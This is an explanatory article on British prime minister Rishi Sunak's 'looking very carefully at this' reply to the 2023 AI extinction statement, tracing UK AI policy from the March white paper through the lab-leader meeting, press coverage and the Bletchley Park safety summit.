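# Rishi Sunak's "looking very carefully at this" response to the 2023 AI extinction statement

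## March to May 2023: British AI policy, the meeting with the lab leaders and the extinction statement

On 31 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, shared on Twitter a one-sentence warning about the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." Several hundred scientists and executives had signed the warning, published the day before. People remember the post because a serving head of government responded publicly to such a warning, and because five months later he hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park.

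The post came at the end of a spring in which British ministers had changed how they talked about AI but had left their policy more or less the same.

### A light touch and £100 million

Ministers had set out that policy in a white paper, a document in which a British government announces its plans. It appeared on 29 March 2023, according to Punching Up's *The AI white paper explained* (2023), under the title "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation". In it the government left AI to the regulators that already existed, such as those for data protection and competition, and proposed no new one. The motive was partly commercial. Ministers hoped that light rules would encourage AI firms to base themselves in Britain, as Google's DeepMind already did, wrote Hayward (2023), in *Is the government’s approach to AI hardening?*

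In April the government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, a team inside government with an initial £100 million. Foundation models are large AI systems that developers can adapt to many different tasks, such as the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT. According to TIME's profile of the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, who was on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI firms, he helped to design the taskforce on the pattern of Britain's COVID-19 vaccine unit. The taskforce later became the AI safety research body that the profile describes, but in May 2023 its job was wider. Officials then linked it first to building up British AI capability and improving public services, and only after that to safety.

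Some people in Whitehall seem to have been more worried about AI than the white paper suggested. On 13 May the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a former adviser to both Downing Street and the White House, told The Times that ministers were favouring a light touch even though civil servants had warned of an existential threat. LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023) reported the interview. In this debate, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some similarly permanent loss of humanity's future. Russell's account of the civil servants' advice is secondhand, so it is weak evidence on its own. If he was right, though, British officials were discussing existential risk from AI more than two weeks before the extinction statement came out.

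### "Guardrails" on the way to Hiroshima

Sunak's own tone changed on 18 May, during his trip to Japan for the G7 summit in Hiroshima. He told the journalists travelling with him that AI could help the economy, society and public services, but that this had to happen "safely and securely, and with guardrails in place". In the same sentence, quoted in LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023), he said that guardrails had "been our regulatory approach" all along. The Press Association nevertheless called his remarks a hardening in tone and pointed to the title of the white paper, then less than two months old. Guardrails became his usual word for limits on AI that year, and it conveniently left open whether he meant voluntary promises or laws.

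The National's *Rishi Sunak says guardrails needed to keep AI safe*, published the next morning, also contains the phrase about hardening. The two reports share so much wording that they probably come from the same agency copy, so they should count as one reporter's judgement.

Sunak's official spokesman said that no country could solve the problem of AI alone, that the British approach was "nimble and iterative", and that the government's starting point was safety and public confidence. These reasons for having safeguards had been just as good seven weeks earlier. The spokesman named no event, adviser or evidence that had changed the prime minister's position since March.

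Reporters added their own context. BT Group, the telecoms company, had just announced up to 55,000 job cuts by the end of the decade as it shifted towards AI and automated services. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, had compared AI's possible effect on jobs to that of the industrial revolution. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind modern AI, had left Google at the start of the month and called some of the dangers of chatbots "quite scary". Looking back in June, Hayward attributed the government's harder line to a mixture of apocalyptic warnings from some scientists and public panic about ChatGPT. Any of these could plausibly have influenced Sunak's choice of words, but no known evidence ties it to one in particular. The talks in Hiroshima cannot be the cause, because the Press Association's report went out on the evening of 18 May and the summit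 opened on the 19th.

### The meeting of 24 May

After returning home, Sunak met the chief executives of three AI labs in Downing Street on the evening of Wednesday 24 May: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. LBC's *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears* (2023) named them that night. Chloe Smith, the science and technology secretary, also attended. All three lab leaders had already met President Biden and Vice President Harris that month to talk about regulation.

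The same day, the government published a joint text, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Most of it makes the expected points that AI is "the defining technology of our time", that its success depends on having the right guardrails, and that regulation has to keep pace. The government presented its "agile response" as the approach it had already outlined in the white paper, so it is hard to read the meeting as a break with the policy of March. The sentence that drew attention described the risks discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The participants also talked about voluntary measures the labs were considering and possible ways to collaborate internationally on safety and regulation.

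The lab leaders agreed to work with the government so that its approach kept up with the technology, and to work closely with the taskforce. The second commitment appears in a passage about public services. A separate sentence afterwards covers the taskforce's safety work and the hope that it would "inform international approaches".

The joint text doesn't mention a summit or early government access to the companies' models, both of which later became central. It comes closest to a summit in the claim that Britain was "well placed to lead the international discussion" on guardrails, and closest to early access in the promise to cooperate with the taskforce.

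The phrase "existential threats" comes from the joint text, though many people have since treated it as Sunak's own. The sentence's subject is "the PM and CEOs", so a reader cannot tell who raised the matter. Panickssery (2023) posted the text on a forum for people interested in effective altruism, under the title *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs*. Within a day, Spencer Becker-Kahn replied that the quotation marks in the title should go because they implied a quotation from Sunak that did not exist. Still, somebody in Downing Street had agreed to publish the phrase, and a British government would have chosen such words for a press notice deliberately.

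Commentators disagreed about how much government policy had changed. Punching Up concluded on 27 May that the recent talks had already made the white paper out of date, as regulation and discipline replaced experimentation and growth. Four days later Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still called the government "keenly light touch". Hayward's description is more accurate, because ministers had proposed no new law or regulator, and the measures discussed on 24 May were voluntary for the labs.

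### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, published the statement on 30 May. The full statement is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The idea of using a single sentence came from David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge. A longer letter gives each potential signatory more to object to. The organisers had a recent example in the March open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed it, including Elon Musk, but few people from the leading labs had. Hendrycks told the New York Times that the Center for AI Safety had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that dilutes the message, as Roose (2023)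 reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The preamble to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* gives a second purpose, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private.

More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of release. They included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not signed, and neither had any of Meta's leaders, which the Center pointed out in its press release. Musk was not on the list either, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023). Signatories from outside computing included the constitutional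 lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, who told Fortune that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years before.

The brief statement did not specify how extinction might come about, how likely it was, what to do about it or who should do it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out this gap. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement but then partly took back his endorsement on his blog, saying he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and not on the word "extinction". A commenter brought this up under the LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*. The statement's vagueness also made it easy for a prime minister to welcome. Because it proposed no measures, Sunak could say he was looking at it carefully without accepting or refusing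 any.

The main objection was that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing, and that this suits the companies. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* included several versions of it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had earlier told the BBC that current AI was nowhere near capable enough to cause such disasters, and that fear of them drew attention away from near-term harms. Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI worried more about biased automated decisions that nobody can contest, misinformation, and the wealth and power a few private firms had gained from other people's work. LeCun dismissed the prophecies of doom altogether.

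Hendrycks replied that people should not set present and future risks against each other, and that "addressing some of the issues today can be useful" for later ones. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he compared AI with pandemics, which few people had thought about before COVID-19, and argued that it was not too early to set up institutions. This is a fair answer to Narayanan's point about capability, because Narayanan was talking about the systems of 2023 and the statement concerns future ones. It is a weaker answer to the concern about attention. A government can in principle work on both kinds of risk, but a prime minister's time is limited, and Sunak spent some of it on 24 May meeting three chief executives.

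The reply also does not address the companies' motives. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, later did so in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. It argued that existential concerns often crowded out material harms in the policy fights of 2023 and drew attention away from enforcing existing laws. It added that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision. That is a reason to doubt that the executives gave up much by signing. But commercial motives do not explain why Hinton, who had just left Google, and Bengio, a university professor, signed. They also do not easily explain Meta's absence, since Meta had much the same commercial interests as the other companies.

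### Did Sunak ask about the statement before it existed in public?

The best-known account of the Downing Street meeting does not fit these dates. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety*, published in January 2025, about twenty months after the meeting, cited two people with knowledge of it. It reported that Sunak and his officials sat across the cabinet table from the lab leaders and some of their advisers. In this account, after a polite conversation about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised the visitors by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a "worrying declaration" that put AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to the summit that Britain was planning for November, and got each of them to agree to give the government access to new models before release.

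The description of the declaration matches only the extinction statement. It can't refer to the March pause letter, because the three men had not signed it. But the Center published the statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting on 24 May.

One explanation is that Downing Street had heard of the statement while it was circulating privately. It certainly did circulate before publication. The organisers first showed it to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it then reached several of the major labs, where employees signed, as Roose reported. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, which must have taken some time for more than 350 people. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement complained that no new names had appeared since at least a day before the launch, so a list existed by 29 May. Hassabis has since recalled that he thought long and hard before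 signing. The lab leaders could well have signed by 24 May, but none of this evidence gives a date that early, and no known document shows that Sunak or his staff had the text before publication. Clifford had contacts at the labs and would have been an obvious person to pass it on, but that is a guess.

The other explanation is that TIME's sources, recalling events from a year and a half before, mixed up the meeting with conversations that took place after 30 May. The omissions in the joint text fit this explanation but don't prove it, since governments often leave unfinished plans out of press notices. Sunak first announced the summit in June, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), and TIME's profile of Clifford also dates the access deals to June. These dates don't settle much, because an informal understanding in May could have preceded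 an announcement in June. TIME's 2025 article describes the access promise as one Sunak "had struck weeks earlier", with technical details that nobody had yet worked out.

A smaller detail slightly favours the view that TIME's account merges separate events. The account describes the statement only as something the visitors had signed and Sunak had found alarming. If he had confronted three chief executives with an unpublished document, that would have been the most striking part of the story, and one would expect the sources or the reporter to mention it, but none of them do. Sunak did not mention it either on 31 May, when he told reporters about the previous week's meeting as proof that the government was already at work. This is an argument from silence, so it carries little weight, and it bears only on the question about the signatures. Sunak may still have raised the summit and model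 access on 24 May, whether or not he knew about the statement.

If the sources did merge two events, the statement did not prompt the meeting, and the government had been discussing existential threats with the lab leaders before the statement was published. If they did not, Sunak had known about the statement for at least a week when he posted about it on 31 May.

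## 31 May 2023: what Sunak wrote and said, and how it was reported

Sunak's four-sentence post began, "The government is looking very carefully at this." He wrote that the week before he had stressed to AI companies "the importance of putting guardrails in place" so that development would be safe and secure. "But we need to work together," he added, which was why he had raised the issue at the G7 and would do so again when he visited the US.

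Reynolds (2023) quoted Sunak's post in full in a Press Association explainer, *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction*, which the Independent put online at 15:16 on Wednesday 31 May. Reynolds wrote that Sunak had retweeted the statement that day. ITV News' *Should Artificial Intelligence be regulated after warnings humanity could face 'extinction'?* gives the same text and day, but most of the article follows the agency copy almost word for word, so it adds little independent confirmation. The date also fits the post itself, since the statement had come out on the Tuesday and "last week" matches the Downing Street meeting of 24 May.

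### The remark to broadcasters

Sunak also used the sentence when he spoke to broadcasters about the warning. He began with the benefits of AI to the economy and society, and the BBC quoted his examples of helping paralysed people to walk and discovering new antibiotics. He said this had to happen safely and securely, which was why he had met the heads of the AI companies to discuss guardrails and "the type of regulation that should be put in place". He said people would be concerned by reports that AI posed an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars, and he wanted them "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this".

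It is not certain which day he said it. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* dates the remark to Tuesday, and the BBC gave no day. Tuesday is possible, because the statement was already public and "last week" fits either day. But STV was careless about weekdays elsewhere in the same article. It says Geoffrey Hinton addressed a conference at MIT "on Wednesday", but he gave that talk on 3 May. Reynolds, writing on Wednesday afternoon, quoted the post but not the remark, which is slightly odd if the prime minister had made it on camera the day before. If STV is right, Sunak said the words before he wrote them. The same eight words appear in both the remark and the post, which suggests that his staff had prepared the line.

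Sunak went further in his spoken remarks than in the post. He himself spoke of existential risk, unlike in the joint text of 24 May, although he attributed the claim to "the reports". He also mentioned regulation, while the post mentioned only guardrails. He didn't say whether he meant new laws, and the white paper's system of existing regulators would also have counted as a "type of regulation".

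Sunak's wish to reassure people changes the meaning of his words more than either of these. The Center for AI Safety had published its sentence to bring experts' worst fears into the open, and Sunak wanted to calm people who had now heard them. He told them the government was looking carefully at the risks, without saying that the experts were wrong or exaggerating. That comforts only someone who expects the government's attention to lead to action. A week later in Washington he was still trying to calm people without dismissing the risks, and said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering", according to *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (McGrath, 2023).

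### What the sentence committed him to

When someone shares a post and writes "this" above it, "this" normally means what they shared. Reynolds and ITV both took it that way and wrote that the government was looking very carefully at the statement. Taken literally, that is an odd promise, because the statement is a single sentence with no proposals, and there is little to study in it apart from whether to agree.

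In its headline, STV took "this" to mean the risk of extinction. The broadcast remark supports that reading, because Sunak said "this" straight after mentioning the reports that AI poses an existential risk.

The rest of the post suggests a still broader meaning. Sunak wrote that he had "raised it at the @G7", and that summit opened eleven days before the Center published the statement. So "it" can hardly be the statement, and must mean something like guardrails or AI safety in general. If he meant the same thing by "this", he was telling his followers that the government was looking carefully at AI safety, which ministers would have said at any time that spring. In the agency's paraphrase, Reynolds wrote that the government was looking at the statement, and in the next sentence that Sunak had raised "it" at the G7, although the statement had not been published by then.

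Probably nobody in Downing Street chose between these meanings. Sunak's broadcast remark is the best guide to what he had in mind, since he stated the concern there, and it is hard to argue from it that he was talking only about AI policy in general. But the written post, which is the lasting version, is vaguer.

British ministers say they are looking carefully at something when they have not decided what to do about it, or do not want to announce a decision. Sunak promised study but gave no date and named no department, which left the government free to conclude that nothing needed to change. He did not write that he agreed extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, and he did not mention legislation. He wrote "is looking", which presented the work as already under way.

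Sunak also did not sign the statement, though some politicians in office did, including the US congressman Ted Lieu and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. Signing would have put his name to the claim that AI belongs in the same class of danger as pandemics and nuclear war. By sharing the statement, he passed it on to his followers and promised it some attention. If he had thought the warning foolish, he would have ignored it or added a line about keeping things in proportion. The post is therefore decent evidence that he considered the warning respectable, but weak evidence that he believed it. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), delivered that October, is better evidence of his own view because he quoted the statement in it himself.

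### How reporters and campaigners retold it

The press reports were mostly accurate about Sunak's words but looser about the context. STV changed "the government is looking" to say that "he" was looking, which made the concern sound more personal. Reynolds and ITV both wrote that Sunak had spoken the previous week about dangers ranging up to "existential threats", but the phrase came from the joint text.

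Under the heading "What is the UK doing?", ITV covered the post, the G7, the coming American trip and the previous week's call for guardrails, but did not mention the white paper. STV News covered British policy better, explaining the plan to rely on existing regulators and adding that the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, had promised close to £1 billion for a supercomputer and a research facility to help British developers compete.

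Campaigners treated the post as a result of the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published the following week, cites it under the claim that policymakers "are paying attention to AI risks", which is a fair and fairly modest reading. But the newsletter makes a small timing error by placing Sunak's talk with the companies in "a meeting last week", apparently repeating his own "last week" a week later. This puts the meeting in the same week as the statement, so a reader could easily take it for part of Sunak's response. He had held it six days before the statement came out.

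Samoylov, in *Update from Campaign for AI Safety*, went much further. His group wanted a moratorium on large-scale AI development. He called it the week's "big global news" that Sunak had "promised to look into AI existential risk", congratulated David Krueger and the Center on the achievement, and urged supporters to go "all the way to a moratorium". But Sunak had described something he said the government was already doing, rather than making a new promise. As proof, he had cited the G7 and the company meeting, both of which came before the statement. The statement clearly prompted the post, but the post is not evidence that the statement had prompted anything else by then, let alone that Sunak was moving towards a moratorium.

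Later accounts usually quote only the first of the post's four sentences, leaving out most of what could correct Samoylov's version. Quoted alone, that sentence suggests that a government had only just taken notice, but the full post reads more like a progress report from a politician who wanted credit for having already started. The short version also omits the post's one specific commitment, to raise the subject in the United States, which people could later check. It also omits the point that countries had to work together, which was the closest Sunak came to what the statement asked for. The signatories wanted a *global* priority, and a British prime minister could set priorities only for Britain.

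### The White House's answer to the same statement

A reporter also raised the statement at a White House briefing on 30 May, asking press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre whether President Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk on the level of nuclear war and pandemics. She didn't say whether he did. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time, said that the country had to mitigate its risks before it could seize the opportunities, and reminded companies of their duty to make products safe before release. She also described the statement as a letter "from Elon Musk and CEOs", probably thinking of the March pause letter, which Musk had signed.

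The next day, the day of Sunak's post, another reporter asked National Security Council spokesman John Kirby whether the council took the warning seriously. Kirby mentioned a recent meeting with technology chief executives, talked of promise and peril, and said Biden wanted a strong partnership between government and industry. He finished, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously." The exchange is in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Council Coordinator* (2023). The Washington Examiner (2023) reported it alongside a speech in which Biden told Air Force Academy graduates that some scientists were "very worried that A.I. can actually overtake human thinking".

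Kirby's reply was nearly the same as Sunak's. Both men used a strong adverb and an unexplained "this", and both cited a recent meeting with chief executives as proof of effort. Neither endorsed the statement or announced a measure. Kirby's "extremely seriously" is, if anything, stronger than Sunak's "very carefully". But Sunak was the head of a government, and he published his response himself with the warning attached. Kirby was a spokesman answering one of the last questions in a session of about 40 minutes, most of it on Ukraine, China and other foreign affairs.

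The Center for AI Safety found the change in Washington more striking. It recalled in its newsletter that Jean-Pierre had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months before. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* covered that exchange, in which the reporter Peter Doocy told her of the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that a six-month pause was far too little. The center also pointed to a new federal research plan that called for work on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's. That line in the plan is a firmer sign of official interest than either government's reply to the press.

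### Careful looking and a light touch

On the day of the post, Hayward wrote in the New Statesman that "it's at times like these that people turn to their government for some reassurance". Without mentioning Sunak's words, he described the problem with them. Under the white paper, AI would fall to existing regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive and the equality commission. Hayward wrote that one worry was that they would lack the powers to curtail the dangers.

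That worry is especially serious for extinction risk. A workplace safety inspector can deal with a dangerous machine, and an equality watchdog can deal with a biased hiring tool, but neither has an obvious role when a company trains a general-purpose model that might be dangerous in itself. Sunak said the government was looking "very carefully" at this risk, but its policy was made for other problems.

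Ministers could reasonably reply that they had always called their approach "iterative", so looking carefully was how the policy was supposed to develop. They had also set up the taskforce, and they could argue that a law passed in Westminster would not bind a lab in San Francisco, which is a good reason to begin with the G7 and Washington. In October Sunak added that governments should not rush to write laws for something they did not yet understand. These points explain why there was no bill in May 2023, but not what the government would have to find before it acted. Sunak gave no hint of that in the post or to the broadcasters.

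Some observers thought the policy was about to change. The law firm Ropes & Gray wrote in *Is the UK's approach to AI regulation evolving* that Sunak was "apparently leaning towards revising" the white paper's proposals, but gave no source. Sanchez Graells (2023) wrote on 7 June, in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. That is plausible if it covers all of that spring's warnings, but less so for the statement alone, because Sunak had already begun talking about guardrails on 18 May.

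Sanchez Graells also doubted the international part of Sunak's message. Sunak had told broadcasters that Britain could play a "leadership role" in regulating AI, but the Information Commissioner's Office, one of the regulators that would have to carry out the white paper, had pointed out shortcomings in it. The EU was close to completing an AI Act it had begun in 2021, and had just set up three joint expert groups on AI with the United States. Sanchez Graells thought it was unclear what Britain would contribute to these efforts.

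Sunak's promise to raise AI in Washington faced a similar difficulty. According to Hayward, British officials had already tried and failed to persuade the White House to set up something like the EU's trade and technology council with the United States. On 30 May, when Jean-Pierre announced Sunak's visit, she listed Ukraine, energy security, the climate, economic ties and Northern Ireland as subjects for the two leaders, but did not mention AI.

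## June to November 2023: from the post to the Bletchley Park summit

Sunak did raise AI in the United States, where he had a summit to announce. On Wednesday 7 June, a week after the post, the government said that Britain would host "the first major global summit on AI safety" that autumn. Its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, gave no date, venue or guest list. The government wanted countries, companies and researchers to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks, including those from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

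Officials also wrote that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons. They plainly meant the statement, though they undercounted its signatories, and "endanger humanity" is softer than "extinction". They presented the warning as background and didn't call it the reason for the summit. They wrote that the summit would build on talks at the G7 and two other international bodies, and listed Sunak's May meeting with the lab leaders among his recent discussions. Hassabis and Amodei both gave approving quotes, so at least two of the labs knew of the plan before the public.

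Sunak made his remark about "scaremongering" to Sky News in Washington the same day. He attributed the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics to "the creators themselves". He said people would "rightly be worried" to hear it, and that this was why he had been bringing the companies together to discuss guardrails. McGrath wrote that Sunak "appeared to acknowledge" the scale of the risks, and Sunak's words don't support a stronger claim. By crediting the warning to AI's creators, he also left out the many academics who signed it. This made the warning sound like an admission by the companies, so talking to them looked like the natural response.

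The trip brought him some American support. Soon afterwards, when the UK Government appointed the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce, it reported that President Biden thought Britain was "well-placed to lead the international effort" on AI safety.

### "Early or priority access"

In *PM London Tech Week speech*, delivered on 12 June, Sunak (2023) compared the coming summit to the annual UN climate conferences and said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. His government still had no plans for an AI law. He also described the taskforce's £100 million as money for AI safety, although in the spring officials had put British AI capability and public services first.

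Sunak's main news was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised the government "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". A lab could keep the promise by granting either kind of access. With early access, officials could test a model before its release, when the company could still fix or delay it. Priority access might only put officials ahead of other outside researchers, perhaps after the launch.

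The meaning of "access" was just as unclear. TIME later reported that Downing Street had negotiated the wording with the labs but not the technical details. Officials might get a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and be able to examine its inner workings. They might get a copy on secure government computers, where they could test it with classified material. Or they might connect to a model on the company's own machines, where its staff could watch the tests.

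The government asked for the weights, and the labs refused. Anyone who holds a model's weights can run the model, so the labs regarded them as their most valuable property and had spent millions protecting them from theft. They also expected that if they gave the weights to one government, others would ask for them, including undemocratic ones. An Anthropic spokesperson said that sharing weights would have "significant security implications" and suggested an API instead, which lets outsiders send queries to a model that stays with the company. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* relayed this from the Financial Times. Officials were still negotiating when Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies' Technology* (2023) summarised the same Financial Times report on 29 September, more than three months after Sunak had announced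 the deal.

The government eventually gave up its request for the weights. According to TIME, officials found that they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and they admitted in private that asking had been a mistake. The labs agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed to keep classified information out of their questions, so they would ask about a harmless virus, for example, and infer what the model could do with a dangerous one. The compromise was workable for that kind of testing, but no law obliged the companies to share anything, and officials had learned that they had to avoid annoying them.

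### The speech of 26 October

Six days before the summit, Sunak quoted the statement in full in a speech at the Royal Society in London. His government had just published papers on the risks of AI. In one, officials found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier systems, as quoted in The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics or nuclear* (2023).

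Sunak listed the risks of AI, starting with chemical and biological weapons, then terrorism and crime, and finally "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity might lose control of AI completely. He then read out the statement, which he credited to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts". But he added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

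Still, he said the consequences would be "incredibly serious", however unlikely the risks were. When so many of the biggest developers gave such warnings, he said, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act". Like the case for buying insurance, this argument works even if extinction is improbable. But Sunak gave no estimate of the probability, and severity alone would justify acting on almost any imaginable catastrophe. So his case depended on the developers' testimony, which critics of the industry already distrusted.

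Sunak listed three actions. The government would build up its own ability to test AI, hold the summit, and spread the benefits of AI, though the last is not a safety measure. He ruled out a "rush to regulate", both on principle and because AI was not yet well enough understood. This fits badly with his claim in the same speech that only nation states had the power and legitimacy to keep people safe, and that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework". Without a law, officials could check only what companies chose to submit. Peter Kyle, Labour's shadow science secretary, told reporters that he had yet to see concrete proposals for regulating the most powerful models.

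Many reporters turned the quotation into Sunak's own claim. The Independent's headline ended with "Sunak warns". LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023), a Press Association report, also opened by presenting the claim as Sunak's, but later included the attribution and the line about losing sleep. NDTV's *Rishi Sunak Says AI "Could Make It Easier To Build Chemical Weapons* (2023) repeated the claim from the BBC as something he had said. International Business Times UK called it "Sunak's assertion" and omitted the reassurance. The Metro's front page had a "doom-laden warning" that AI could make humanity extinct, according to Tomorrow's Papers, though the paper included his caveats.

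These reports were partly right. Sunak read out the sentence, introduced it with "indeed" and then argued for acting on it, so he more or less adopted it. "Sunak says extinction risk should be a global priority" is a defensible paraphrase, especially as he was about to host a global summit on the subject.

The Independent's headline went further by putting the risk itself "on same scale" as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories had written that the three deserved priority alongside one another, not that they were equally dangerous, and Sunak had called the AI risk unlikely. The paper also reported that he "agreed with experts" about the extinction threat. He didn't say so in the speech. He may have said it when he took questions from reporters that day, but the paper gave no quotation. It was odder that some articles cut the line about losing sleep, since Sunak had borrowed the sentence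 about extinction but that line was his own.

Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* made the opposite mistake. Its opening line described AI risks as serious "but nothing to lose sleep over", applying to all of them a reassurance that Sunak had offered only for the most extreme risk, and only for "right now". Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, conveyed both sides of the speech better. He joked that "Dr Doom" would suit the prime minister at certain points, then explained that Sunak's answer was research and cooperation with other governments, without a rush to regulate.

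### What the summit produced

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and other British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Before the summit, British officials pressed other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to a draft seen by Bloomberg and reported by Fortune (2023).

In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union accepted that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. The declaration described loss of control more drily, as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want them to. It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". The signatories called it "especially urgent"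 to understand the risks better and work out how to address them. They also recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which echoes the title of the British white paper. The declaration described the danger more mildly than the Center for AI Safety's statement had, and it promised further study. But both the United States and China signed it, which few people had expected.

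China took no part in the testing arrangements, and its delegates were absent on the second day, as Rappler reported. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called these arrangements a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to test new models before release. The underlying document, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is worded more cautiously. Ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests before and after release, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. The document did not commit any company to hand over a particular model by a particular date, or to hold back one that did badly. In the UK Government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Australia's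 deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, welcomed the plan but warned that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

Britain's main contribution was the AI Safety Institute, or AISI, which Sunak had announced in the October speech. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* explains that the taskforce became the institute, with Hogarth still in charge. Its staff were to test frontier models before and after release for everything from bias to the "most unlikely but extreme risk" of humanity losing control, and had to be ready for the models that companies were expected to launch in 2024. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives AISI's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. That was a modest aim, since a government can foresee a danger without having the power to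 stop it. AISI was still the most concrete result of Sunak's year of AI diplomacy, because it had staff and a budget.

The countries also backed an international scientific report on frontier AI. Sunak wanted something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report's writing group, with advice from a panel of experts from the participating countries. Bengio was one of the best-known signatories of the May statement. He was also an adviser to the British government and the world's most-cited computer scientist, which would be reason enough to choose him even if he had not signed.

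The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists the harder proposals that participants left for later summits, which South Korea and France had agreed to host. Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others proposed that developers should have to prove some models safe before releasing them, or that governments should begin testing models while companies were still training them. Hello Rayo's *Sunak hails 'historic' AI agreement at Bletchley summit* (2023) reports that Sunak said at the end of the summit that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, but that for now it was better to move quickly without laws.

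### Complaints about the agenda and the guest list

Computer Weekly reported critics' complaints that the summit concentrated on distant dangers and that the wrong people were invited. At a Royal Society event on 25 October, Ben Brooks of the AI firm Stability AI said the emphasis on frontier risks favoured "a small basket of speculative risks" over everyday ones. Gina Neff, who ran a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, was more worried about a few firms using AI to dictate the terms of the economy, and said such questions "aren't on the table at the summit". Andrew Pakes of the Prospect trade union objected that the organisers had left out workers and unions.

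Some attendees had similar worries. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil society representatives at the summit, praised the testing commitments but warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Axios, *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*, 2023).

The government replied in the chair's summary that work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms. It could point to the Declaration, which mentions bias, privacy and fairness, and to AISI's remit, which includes social harms. About 150 people attended the summit, and ministers told Parliament that they had gathered views from "hundreds of UK stakeholders" beforehand.

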